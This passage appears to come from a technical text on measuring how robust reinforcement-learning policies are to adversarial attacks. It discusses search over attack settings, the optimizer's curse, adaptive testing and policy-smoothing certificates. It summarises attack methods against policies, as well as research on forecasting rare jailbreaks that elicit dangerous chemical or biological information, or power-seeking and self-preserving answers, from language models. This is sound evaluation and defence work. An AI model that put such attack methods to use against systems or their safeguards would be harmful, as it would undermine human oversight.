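To bound the coverage gap, the evaluator needs an assumption that links the attacks tried to those not tried. One such assumption is that similar settings give similar strengths. Suppose an attack has d numerical settings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that changing every setting by at most x changes the strength by at most Lx. The strength is then Lipschitz continuous in the settings, with constant L.

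The evaluator divides each setting's range into g equal parts and uses the midpoints, which gives a grid of gᵈ attacks. Every attack in the space is then within 1/(2g) of a grid point in each setting, so

coverage gap ≤ L/(2g).

To keep the gap below η, the evaluator needs g = L/(2η) points per setting, rounded up, and (L/(2η))ᵈ attacks in all.

In the running case, half of the 0.1 tolerance can go to the coverage gap and half to estimation error. If L = 1, each setting needs ten points, and the equal-allocation formula applies with a tolerance of 0.05.

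| Settings (d) | Attacks on the grid | Episodes per attack | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4,794 | 47,940 |
| 2 | 100 | 6,636 | 663,600 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,478 | 8,478,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,320 | 103,200,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 14,004 | 14,004,000,000 |

With more than two settings, allowing a larger coverage gap and using a coarser grid takes fewer episodes than splitting the tolerance evenly. For four settings, using eight grid points for each reduces the total from 103 million episodes to 70 million, too small a reduction to change the overall conclusion.

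The number of random draws needed also grows exponentially. Bai and colleagues explain that at least one draw has to land in a small box around the strongest attack, and the box's share of the space shrinks exponentially as the number of settings grows. With four settings, a box of width 0.1 fills one ten-thousandth of the space, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes 29,956 draws, about three times the number of attacks in the grid. If the strongest attack lies in a corner, only a sixteenth of the box is inside the space, and the number of draws rises to about 479,000. Bai and colleagues also prove that no other distribution needs fewer draws than the uniform one to cover every function with a given L. Any other distribution gives some region less weight, and the strongest attack may lie there.

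Random draws can still beat a grid when only a few settings matter, although the evaluator usually doesn't know that in advance. For example, if only one of two settings affects an attack's strength, a ten-by-ten grid tests only ten values of that setting, while 100 random draws test 100.

The weakest part of the argument is that the evaluator doesn't know L. If two tried attacks are 0.1 apart and differ in strength by 0.3, then L is at least 3, but the evaluator can't rule out a larger L from any set of tried attacks. If the evaluator assumes L is 1 and it is actually 5, a grid over three settings will have 1,000 attacks when it needs 125,000. Attack strength doesn't vary smoothly with some settings, such as the choice of attack method. For a learned attacker, a small change in the learning rate may determine whether training succeeds, so the attacker's strength could jump between neighbouring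 settings.

### Gaussian-process search

A Gaussian process replaces the fixed limit L with a statistical model of how strengths vary. It treats the strengths of all the attacks as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as their settings get further apart. Once the evaluator has run some attacks, the model gives a predicted strength and a standard deviation for every other attack. The evaluator then runs the attack with the highest sum of predicted strength and a multiple of the standard deviation, so the episodes go to regions where attacks look strong or that remain unexplored.

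Suppose each attack's strength has a standard deviation of 0.3 before any testing, and the correlation between the strengths of two attacks a distance x apart is exp(−x²/0.08). After one exact measurement, the standard deviation is 0.03 for an attack 0.02 away and 0.14 for one 0.1 away. For an attack 0.4 away it is still 0.30, so the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty there. If the model is right, the evaluator can rule out regions of weak attacks after a few measurements, whereas a grid would test them as densely as regions of strong attacks.

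But the evaluator has to choose the correlation formula or fit it to the attacks already tried. If an attack has a strength of 0.9 but works only within 0.01 of one setting, a measurement 0.02 away might give 0.1. The model would then predict a strength close to 0.1 for the strong attack, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the search would skip it. Fitting the formula to the tried attacks can't reveal such a spike unless one of them lands on it. Having many settings also remains a problem, because most of the space is then far from every tried attack.

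### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Another approach uses the distribution of attack strengths and makes no assumption about the settings. If the strongest attack gets stronger as the sample grows from ten to 100 to 1,000 attacks, the trend may show how strong the strongest of a million would be.

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They wanted to know whether, if 100 attempts to extract dangerous information from a language model fail, any of, say, 100,000 attempts would work. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful answer. The query corresponds to an attack configuration, and its elicitation probability to the attack's strength.

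Their method works as follows.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a random sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where "share" is the fraction of queries scoring at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the strongest of n queries.

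The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of distributions approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel form. In the forecast, −ln p then shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in n. For example, if p is 0.0001 at the threshold for the strongest 1% of queries and 0.001 at the threshold for the strongest 0.1%, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives a p of about 0.006 for the strongest of 10,000 queries, 0.02 for the strongest of 100,000 and 0.05 for the strongest of a million.

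To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four models, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

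Most of those probabilities were tiny, and the results for larger ones are easier to compare with the running case, where the tolerance is 0.1. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers to each query and counted how many contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. In another, they varied a model's instructions and recorded how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 overall, but it was 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most needed.

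These forecasts have no failure probability δ, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. The fit uses only ten scores, so it varies with the sample, which may be too small to show how the tail behaves. The fit also can't reveal an isolated strong attack. In the example of 1,000 attacks, a sample of 100 usually contains only attacks of strength 0.1, so the ten scores are equal and a line fitted to them can't predict an attack of strength 0.9.

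The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample and that the people sending them don't adapt to the model, but an attacker in a robustness evaluation does adapt. The forecast at n = K estimates the strongest attack in a search space only if the evaluator samples from that space at random.

Many of the experiments computed the probabilities directly from the language model, with no sampling error. An evaluator of a robot has to estimate each strength from episodes, and sampling error tends to make the ten highest estimates too high. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues study how to estimate the probabilities of such rare outputs with less sampling. According to a forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, their importance sampling is 10 to 20 times more efficient. It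 reduces the sampling needed for each query but doesn't cover queries that nobody has sent.

The forecasts may be most useful for deciding where to search. Jones and colleagues compared two language models as generators of attack queries, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much per query as the other. From a small sample of each model's queries, they predicted which model would find the stronger attack for the same total cost. They were right in 63% of 223 cases, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

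### An attacker that chooses at every step

Each attack so far has had a handful of settings, but an attacker that sees the state of the environment and picks a perturbation at every step has far more options. If there are S states and A possible perturbations in each, there are Aˢ deterministic attackers, since any choice in one state can be combined with any choice in another. With 100 states and five perturbations, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹. By the equal-allocation formula, each attacker would need only 32,927 episodes, but nobody could run so many attackers.

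Random draws don't help if strong attackers are rare. Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021) analysed the same question in *Bad-Policy Density* for a learner looking for a good policy. If the learner tests policies drawn at random, the number of episodes it needs depends on the fraction of policies that are good enough, whatever S and A are. For attackers, the equivalent fraction can be tiny. Suppose a policy passes through 20 states and fails only if the attacker picks the right one of two perturbations in each. Only one attacker in 1,048,576 succeeds, and the evaluator would need about 3.1 million random draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

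An attacker that learns from each episode can do much better. Suppose that a wrong choice visibly ends the attack, the environment and policy are deterministic, and the attacker knows the rules. It repeats the choices that worked and tries one of the two perturbations in the first state it hasn't solved. If that perturbation is wrong, the other must be right, so each failed episode reveals the right choice in one state, and the attacker succeeds within 21 episodes. It can skip most of the million alternatives because a failed episode rules out every attacker that makes the same wrong choice in the same state.

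This works more generally because the policy stays fixed during the evaluation, even when an attacker alters what it sees. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of reinforcement learning. In each state the learner takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward.

1. The environment is in state s, and the attacker shows the policy a false state s̃.
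2. The policy picks action a with probability π(a|s̃).
3. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a).

When the true state is s and the attacker shows the policy s̃ instead, the probability of reaching the next state s′ is the sum of π(a|s̃)P(s′|s, a) over all actions a. With π fixed, this probability depends only on s and s̃, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which s̃ is the action. The attacker's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Huan Zhang and colleagues established this equivalence in 2020, and SA-RL attacks rely on it. If the policy kept learning during the attack, the probabilities would keep changing and the equivalence would fail. A policy with memory is less of a problem, because the evaluator can count the memory as part of the state.

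An evaluator can find the best attacker in such a process by working backwards from the last step. At each step, the evaluator compares the A perturbations in each of the S states, given the best choices for later steps. This takes about HSA comparisons for an episode of H steps, but it requires the transition probabilities, which the evaluator has to estimate from episodes.

### How many episodes a learned attacker needs

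Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first lower bound for learning in episodes of fixed length, along with a new upper bound. Both cover processes with a finite number of states and actions. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities are the same at every step, then, apart from logarithmic factors, learning takes at least about

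(SAH²/ε²) ln(1/δ)

episodes, and their algorithm needs at most about S times as many. The tolerance ε here is measured on the scale of the return, which runs from 0 to H.

The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, whose final selection step resembles equal allocation, has the current bound for the more general case in which the transition probabilities may change from step to step. It finds a near-optimal policy, or attacker, within a constant multiple of

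H³SA ln(2/δ)/ε² + H² ln²(2/δ)/ε² + H³S³A (ln(eHSA))⁴ ln(2/δ)

episodes. The leading term matches a lower bound that Domingues and colleagues proved in 2021, and earlier methods had exceeded that bound by logarithmic factors. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the tolerance is ε/H, the leading term becomes HSA ln(2/δ) divided by the square of the tolerance. It grows in proportion to S, whereas the number of attackers grows exponentially.

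But the match holds only for very small tolerances. With 100 states, five perturbations, 50 steps and a tolerance of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, ε is 5. The leading term is then about 9.2 million and the middle term about 1,400. The last term is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, and loosening the tolerance doesn't reduce it. The leading term dominates in the way the theorem requires only if ε is below about 0.00008 on a scale that ends at 50. The constant in front is also unspecified. Learning may take far fewer episodes than the bound, but an evaluator who wants a guarantee at a tolerance of 0.1 can't use the 9.2 million figure.

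The bound by Dann and Brunskill is no more practical. It requires ε to be at most 1, which means a tolerance of at most 0.02 in this example. At 0.02, the main factors alone give about 370 million episodes, and the constants and logarithms in the published algorithm multiply that by more than a million.

Both results nevertheless guarantee that an evaluator who could run that many episodes would find an attacker within ε of the strongest of all Aˢ attackers, with no assumption about smoothness. Random draws cannot guarantee this. The guarantee would even cover attackers that choose differently at different steps, of which there are A to the power SH.

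### Scoring new attackers with old episodes

In principle, *importance weighting*, the correction used earlier for deliberately dangerous starting conditions, lets an evaluator score every attacker from a single batch of episodes instead of running each attacker separately. To estimate the average return under a new attacker from episodes run without an attack, the evaluator gives more weight to the episodes that the attacker would make more likely.

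The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The attacker changes what the policy sees, and so changes the action probabilities, but the transition probabilities given the state and action stay the same and cancel out. The weight of an episode is therefore

the product over all steps of π(action | false state)/π(action | true state).

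The average of weight times return is then an unbiased estimate of the expected return under the new attacker, and the evaluator can compute it without knowing how the environment works. The method requires a policy that chooses its actions at random with known probabilities and has some chance of taking, without an attack, any action it might take under attack. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the method fails as soon as the attack changes an action.

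The weights can vary enormously. Suppose a policy takes the right action with probability 0.9 at each step, and an attack lowers this to 0.5. Each right action multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each wrong one by 0.5/0.1, or 5. This factor has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2.78. After ten independent steps, the mean square of the weight is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000, so the evaluator would need roughly tens of thousands of old episodes to get as much information as from one new episode under the attack. After 50 steps, the mean square is about 10²². The largest possible weight after ten steps is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, and the evaluator would have to use a range of that size in Hoeffding's inequality.

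Reusing episodes works better when the new attacker changes the policy's behaviour only slightly. If the attack lowers the probability of the right action from 0.9 to 0.85, the mean square of the weight after 50 steps is about 4. An evaluator could therefore use episodes from one attack to screen its close neighbours, but the strong attacks that matter most usually change the policy's behaviour the most.

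Andam and colleagues use importance weighting to train robust policies. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under a worst-case attack from the episodes that ordinary training produces, so it needs no extra episodes. To keep the weights under control, they raise the attack limit gradually during training, cut off extreme weights and apply the weighting to short stretches of an episode instead of the whole. They also use estimators that divide by the sum of the weights, which are biased but vary less. In their tests, policies trained with those estimators generally performed better against the strongest attackers.

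A biased estimate may be good enough to guide training, but it can't support a stated tolerance and failure probability. Andam and colleagues still ran new episodes under every attacker for the final evaluation.

### Why neural attackers have no such guarantee

The bounds for learned attackers assume that the attacker visits the same states repeatedly and keeps separate counts for each. The surgical robot's camera image has 50,176 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible images, and the robot would almost never see the same one twice. An attacker here has to use a neural network to generalise from the states it has seen to those it hasn't.

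That removes the steps the proofs need. The network may not be able to represent the best attacker, and training may settle on a mediocre one that no small change improves. The network's predictions also aren't guaranteed to be accurate in states it hasn't visited. Similarly, Jones and colleagues point out that optimising prompts against language models can miss a behaviour because the search fails to reach the best solution or varies the wrong part of the input.

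The results from the simulated robots show that this happens in practice. The best possible attacker of the SA-RL type would be at least as strong as any Robust SARSA or PA-AD attacker, since all three alter the same readings within the same limits. But across six defences on three robots, SA-RL found the strongest attack in only seven of 18 cases. In most of the other 11, it fell short by more than sampling noise would explain. One likely reason is that an SA-RL attacker has to choose a change to every reading at once. PA-AD simplifies the task by choosing a target action and then computing a perturbation that pushes the policy towards it.

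The simpler task didn't produce the strongest attacks either. PA-AD had 1,296 attackers for each policy, three times as many as Robust SARSA, but found the strongest attack in one of 18 cases, compared with ten for Robust SARSA.

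## Adaptive search and re-testing the winner

The evaluator reports the attack that scored highest, whether it came from a grid, a random draw or a trained network. Selecting an attack this way makes its reported score too high on average, even if each attack's score is unbiased on its own. A search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next adds another problem, because the evaluator may not know in advance how many attacks it will try. Running new episodes with the winning attack removes the selection bias from its score but can't show whether a stronger attack exists.

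### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The winner has the highest measured strength of all the attacks tried, including the one that is truly strongest. The truly strongest attack's measured strength is correct on average. The winner's measured strength is therefore, on average, at least as high as the strongest attack's true strength, which is at least as high as the winner's own true strength.

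Suppose that 100 attacks all have a true strength of 0.30, single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the evaluator runs 25 episodes per attack. Each attack's average score then has a standard error of 0.3/√25 = 0.06. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning attack scores about 0.45, which is 0.15 above its true strength. The winner's score is at least 0.10 too high in more than 99% of such searches.

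The table gives the average overstatement for other numbers of equally strong attacks and episodes.

| Attacks | 25 episodes each | 100 episodes each | 400 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Researchers who tune learning algorithms face the same problem. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the bias grows with the number of settings tried and shrinks with the number of runs per setting. It adds that researchers commonly use ten runs or fewer, which makes many published results highly optimistic, especially for algorithms with many settings.

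The overstatement is smaller when the attacks' true strengths differ, but it can persist even when the evaluator usually picks the right attack. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. With equal true values, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With true values one standard error apart, they chose the best option 73% of the time, yet the average overstatement was still 0.54. With true values three standard errors apart, it was 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, because a simulation error in the original had made the overstatement look much smaller, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

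Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can correct the top score without new episodes by pulling each estimate towards the group average. The 2006 paper uses this method, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the true strengths of the 100 attacks vary with a standard deviation of 0.06, the same as the standard error, each score moves halfway to the average of 0.30, and a top score of 0.45 becomes 0.375. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the assumed spread of strengths. A rare attack with a true strength of 0.9 that scored 0.9 would be corrected to 0.60, so the evaluator would understate the attack that matters most.

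### New episodes for the winner

Testing the winning attack on new episodes avoids that assumption. The evaluator fixes the attack and its settings, stops any training of the attacker, chooses a number of episodes, and then runs them from newly drawn starts. Because these episodes played no part in the selection, their average is unbiased, and Hoeffding's inequality applies as it would to a single attack. In the running case, 738 new episodes measure the attack's strength to within 0.05 with probability 0.95, however many attacks were searched. To show only that the attack does at least a certain amount of damage, 600 are enough, because only an overestimate would make that claim false.

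The evaluator must not average the old episodes with the new ones, because the old ones are biased. The old episodes can still count as evidence if the search ran enough of them, as equal allocation does with 1,659 for each of 100 attacks.

A search with 25 episodes per attack followed by 738 for the winner takes 3,238 episodes, compared with 165,900 for equal allocation. However, the smaller plan supports only the claim about the winner's strength. Suppose that one of the 100 attacks has a strength of 0.40 and the other 99 have 0.30. After 25 episodes each, the stronger attack has the highest score only about 22% of the time. In the other 78% of searches, the confirmation run correctly measures about 0.30 for some other attack, and the presence of a stronger attack on the list cannot be seen from its results.

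*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes the two-stage method in general because the second stage doesn't account for uncertainty in the selection. The method therefore tends to underestimate the best achievable performance and to be overconfident in that estimate. When it is used to search for attacks, it tends to underestimate the strongest attack and so overestimate the policy's robustness.

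The second stage is more likely to include the stronger attack if several finalists advance to it. In the same example, that attack is among the top ten about 64% of the time. The evaluator then has to choose again among noisy scores, so each of the ten finalists needs 1,199 new episodes, or 11,990 in all. The resulting guarantee covers only those ten finalists.

If the winner does badly on re-test, the evaluator may search for another candidate and confirm that one, repeating until a result looks impressive. This makes the confirmation runs part of a new selection, so each one needs its own share of the failure probability. With the shares described below, the first confirmation would take 838 episodes, the second 1,115 and the third 1,277.

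### Proposals based on earlier results

Many searches use earlier results to choose which attacks to try next. In *WMAttack*, the search method of Guo and colleagues, a language model proposes the attack configurations. The search starts from configurations that worked on similar tasks, then varies the perturbation size, the number of steps and other settings of those that scored best. It tests candidates on a few episodes and re-runs the most promising ones on more.

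Using feedback doesn't guarantee stronger attacks. Guo and colleagues also tested a simpler search in which a language model sees earlier results but doesn't retrieve configurations from similar tasks. On the Atari games, this search produced an average normalised drop in reward of 0.497, against 0.446 for random search. On 20 simulated control tasks, its average drop was 0.319, slightly smaller than the 0.352 for random search.

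Guo and colleagues tried six language models, and the average drop of 1.034 on the Atari games is the highest of the six results, so the optimizer's curse applies to the choice of model too. The other five results lie between 0.715 and 0.916. All six beat random search, so the advantage over it doesn't depend on which model is used, but its size partly does.

Whether the union bound still holds depends on what the evaluator fixed before the search began. Suppose the evaluator had first run all 7,878 configurations counted earlier from the published ranges, each from the same 2,533 starts. With probability 0.95, every average would be within 0.05 of its true value. A search that then looked up 50 of them, however it chose them, would find only accurate averages. Those 50 averages would be the same if the evaluator had never run the other 7,828. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and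 Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the general rule: if the sample is large enough for a whole class of questions, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively.

An evaluator who draws new episodes for each proposal needs fewer episodes per proposal. Earlier results determine which attack the tenth proposal is, but the new episodes are independent of those results, so Hoeffding's inequality holds as if the attack had been chosen in advance. If the evaluator limits the search to 50 proposals beforehand, the union bound has only 50 terms, and each proposal needs 1,521 episodes instead of 2,533. Either way, the evaluator learns that the winner is within 0.1 of the strongest attack tried, but the coverage gap remains.

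The argument fails if the evaluator adds attacks after seeing results. Suppose the evaluator declares 100 attacks, runs 1,659 episodes for each, finds nothing strong, and keeps adding batches of 100 until a strong attack turns up. Each batch has a failure probability of up to 0.05, so after ten batches the union bound allows a total of up to 0.5. The true chance is usually much lower, because Hoeffding's inequality tends to overestimate the probability of error, but the stated 0.05 is no longer proven. With only 25 episodes per attack, an evaluator who keeps trying attacks of strength 0.30 will reach a score of 0.50 after roughly 2,300 attempts on average. The rules for dropping weak attacks early also assume that the list of attacks is complete before the first episode.

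Language models make it harder to declare the set in advance, because they can write new attack methods as well as choose settings. In principle, the evaluator could declare every program of 1,000 characters. With 100 possible characters, K would be 100¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of K, but each program tried would still need about 922,000 episodes if all the programs ran from the same starts.

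### A failure probability for an open-ended search

An evaluator who can't limit the number of proposals can divide δ among them in the way described earlier for unlimited checks of one average, with a smaller share for each proposal than for the last. Statisticians call this *alpha-spending*. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) describes it as a weighted version of the usual correction for multiple tests, valid however the tests depend on one another. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) analyses shares proportional to 1/k^q for the k-th test. With q = 2, the k-th proposal gets

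6δ/(π²k²).

These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on add up to π²/6.

Putting this share into Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 0.05 in both directions, gives the number of episodes for the k-th proposal:

200 ln(π²k²/(3δ)).

| Proposal (k) | Share of the 0.05 | Episodes for this proposal | Episodes each if the evaluator had fixed k proposals in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 838 | 738 |
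| 10 | 0.00030 | 1,759 | 1,199 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 2,680 | 1,659 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000030 | 3,601 | 2,120 |

Each tenfold increase in k adds about 921 episodes, twice as many as a tenfold increase in a fixed K, because the share shrinks with the square of k. A search that ends after 1,000 proposals uses about 3.2 million episodes, compared with 2.12 million if the evaluator had planned for exactly 1,000. In return, the evaluator can stop at any point, and with probability 0.95 the best-found attack is within 0.1 of the strongest one tried.

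*Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), which deals with medical trials that add new treatments over time, notes that later tests get much stricter thresholds and so have less power to detect an effect. An evaluator of attacks can make up for this by running more episodes, while a medical trial often can't add more patients.

For each proposal, the method requires the evaluator to fix the number of episodes in advance and to run new ones. A second batch of episodes for an old attack counts as a new proposal.

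### Reusing seeds from round to round

Many evaluations run every attack from the same list of environment seeds. If the search uses the results to design the next attack, the attacks can overfit to those starting states. For instance, a fixed perturbation tuned to the 50 cube positions those seeds produce might do much less damage from other positions.

Dwork and colleagues showed how large such an effect can be, using data that contained no pattern. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that also seemed to correlate in the held-out set, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out set because the analyst had used that same set to choose the attributes.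 On new data it was right half the time, as expected with random labels.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where participants submit predictions repeatedly and see a public score each time. Its attack on the scoring system needs no knowledge of the task. The participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote for each item. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the best single set would score about 52.6% by luck and the majority vote about 61%, but neither would do better than chance on new items.

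In general, with k submissions and n labels, this strategy can produce an error of order √(k/n), whereas choosing among k candidates fixed before any feedback gives an error of order √(ln k/n). To limit this error, Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.05, scores between 0 and 1 can improve at most 20 times, so the participant learns little about the hidden labels. The error is then at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses the submissions.

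Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training set with the result on the held-out set. If the two are close, it reports the training result. Otherwise it reports the held-out result with random noise added. It can handle a very large number of comparisons as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the proof has large constants, which Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend for direct use. For 100 attacks, a margin of 0.05 and one allowed case of overfitting, the proof requires about 5.5 million held-out starts.

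An attack search rarely needs either method. Competition organisers reuse labels because new ones are expensive, but an evaluator has to run new episodes for every new attack anyway, and drawing new starts is easy in a simulator. Changing the seeds each round removes the problem. An evaluator who has to keep the same starts, perhaps because a benchmark prescribes them, can use the union bound over the whole declared set, as with the 2,533 starts above.

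Reuse doesn't always do much harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition with 3,600 public labels, and the gaps between public and private scores were no larger than random splits of the data would produce. But those participants weren't trying to exploit the scores, whereas an automated attack search is built to maximize its score. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that the best hyperparameters can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and it recommends separate seeds for tuning and testing.

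### Common seeds for comparing two attacks

Running two attacks from the same starts is good practice when the evaluator draws the seeds after fixing both attacks. Some starts are hard for the policy under any attack, and using the same starts removes much of that variation from the difference between the attacks' scores. If each attack's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.42 for separate starts. Separate starts would take five times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

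Blum and Hardt used paired tests because the leading submissions in the real competition tended to get the same items wrong. Comparing them item by item revealed differences that comparing their averages separately would have missed. Even so, after correction for multiple tests, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the top one.

Common seeds also reduce the optimizer's curse. If all 100 attacks in the earlier example shared their starts and had that correlation, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.07 on average instead of 0.15. But an unusually hard set of starts would then raise all the scores together, and comparing the attacks would not reveal it.

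The evaluator can get both benefits by using one list of seeds for all the attacks in a round, drawing a new list for the next round, and reserving another for the confirmation run. To compare a new proposal with the current leader, the evaluator must then rerun the leader on the new list.

### Signs of trouble in a report

A drop in the winner's score on re-test is the clearest sign of selection bias. In the example with 100 equally strong attacks, the score would drop from about 0.45 to 0.30. The lower score is more reliable, and a drop that large means the candidates' ranking was mostly noise, so a stronger attack may have lost by bad luck. The score can also fall for other reasons, such as different settings or starts in the two runs. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, the average score fell between the first round and the final result.

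If a report gives no separate confirmation episodes, a reader can estimate the likely overstatement from the number of attacks tried and the standard error of each attack's average. The overstatement is about 1.5 standard errors for the best of ten equally strong attacks, 2.5 for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. The count must include attacks the evaluator discarded, but many reports give only the number in the final table.

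If an attack's settings fall outside the declared range, as they did for the six Atari attacks mentioned earlier, the evaluator searched a different space from the one in the report. The winning attack may still be real, and 738 new episodes can establish its strength. But a guarantee computed from the declared K doesn't cover that attack, and readers can't tell how many others fell outside the range unless the evaluator publishes a log of every proposal in the order the search made them.

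## Guarantees that need no attack search

A robustness certificate covers every attack in the threat model, including undiscovered ones. Some certificates require no attack search, so the number of episodes doesn't depend on K. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) introduces *policy smoothing*, which provides such a certificate against attackers who alter a policy's observations. The policy acts on observations with random noise added. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, they can't change the chance of success by much.

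### Policy smoothing step by step

The threat model gives the attacker a budget r for changing observations over a whole episode. The square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in every observation must be at most r. The attacker may use the whole budget at a few critical moments and may react to everything that has happened so far, including the earlier noise.

1. Choose a noise level σ. Before each decision, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the observation. The attacker has to choose each change before seeing the noise for that step.
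2. Run this smoothed policy for m episodes without an attack and count the successes.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the success rate, for example with the Clopper-Pearson method.
4. The certified success rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

Suppose the smoothed policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes. At δ = 0.05, p is 0.883 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.19. Against a budget of r = σ, the certified rate is Φ(0.19), or 57.5%. The table shows how the certified rate changes with the budget and the number of episodes when the measured success rate is 90%.

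| Episodes | p | Certified rate, r = σ/2 | r = σ | r = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.836 | 68% | 49% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.883 | 75% | 58% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.895 | 77% | 60% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0.900 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Beyond 1,000 episodes, running more of them raises the certified rate by only a few percentage points.

### Why the formula holds

The simplest case is a game with one decision and a single number as the observation. Without an attack, the noise is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, and the policy succeeds for some set of noise values with total probability p. An attacker who adds r moves the centre to r. The success set that loses the most probability consists of all values below a threshold, because the shift reduces the probability of low values by the largest factor. The threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p). After the shift, the noise falls below it with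 probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is the certified rate.

Longer episodes are harder to analyse because the attacker can react. The policy's actions may reveal how the noise affected an earlier observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the next change. The perturbed observations over a whole episode then no longer follow a shifted normal distribution, which the standard proof for image classifiers requires. Kumar and colleagues proved that reacting doesn't help in the worst case. They first showed that for any randomized attacker, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm. They then showed that the lowest possible success rate is the same as if the attacker had used the whole budget to change one number in the first observation.

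The one-decision game also shows that the formula can't be improved without more information. If the policy acts correctly only when that number is below the threshold, the attacker can lower the policy's success rate to exactly the certified rate. A particular policy may do much better than its certificate, but its success rate under noise isn't enough to show this.

### The budget takes the place of K

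The number of episodes depends on how large the budget r is compared with the noise σ. For example, certifying a success rate of at least 50% requires Φ⁻¹(p) to be at least r/σ. Even if the smoothed policy never fails, this takes the following number of episodes at δ = 0.05.

| Budget | Episodes without a failure |
|---|---|
| r = σ | 18 |
| r = 2σ | 131 |
| r = 3σ | 2,218 |
| r = 4σ | about 94,600 |
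| r = 5σ | about 10.5 million |

A budget of a few σ is very small for images. The Atari policies in these experiments receive frames of 84 × 84 pixels. Changing every pixel in one frame by σ takes a budget of 84σ, and doing the same in 100 frames takes 840σ. Unless the attacker alters only a few pixels, the certificate therefore covers only changes that are far smaller per pixel than the noise. This also explains how the block-pushing planner could withstand random noise but not an optimised attack of half that size per pixel. In an image with 10,000 values, changing each value by σ/2 takes a budget of 50σ.

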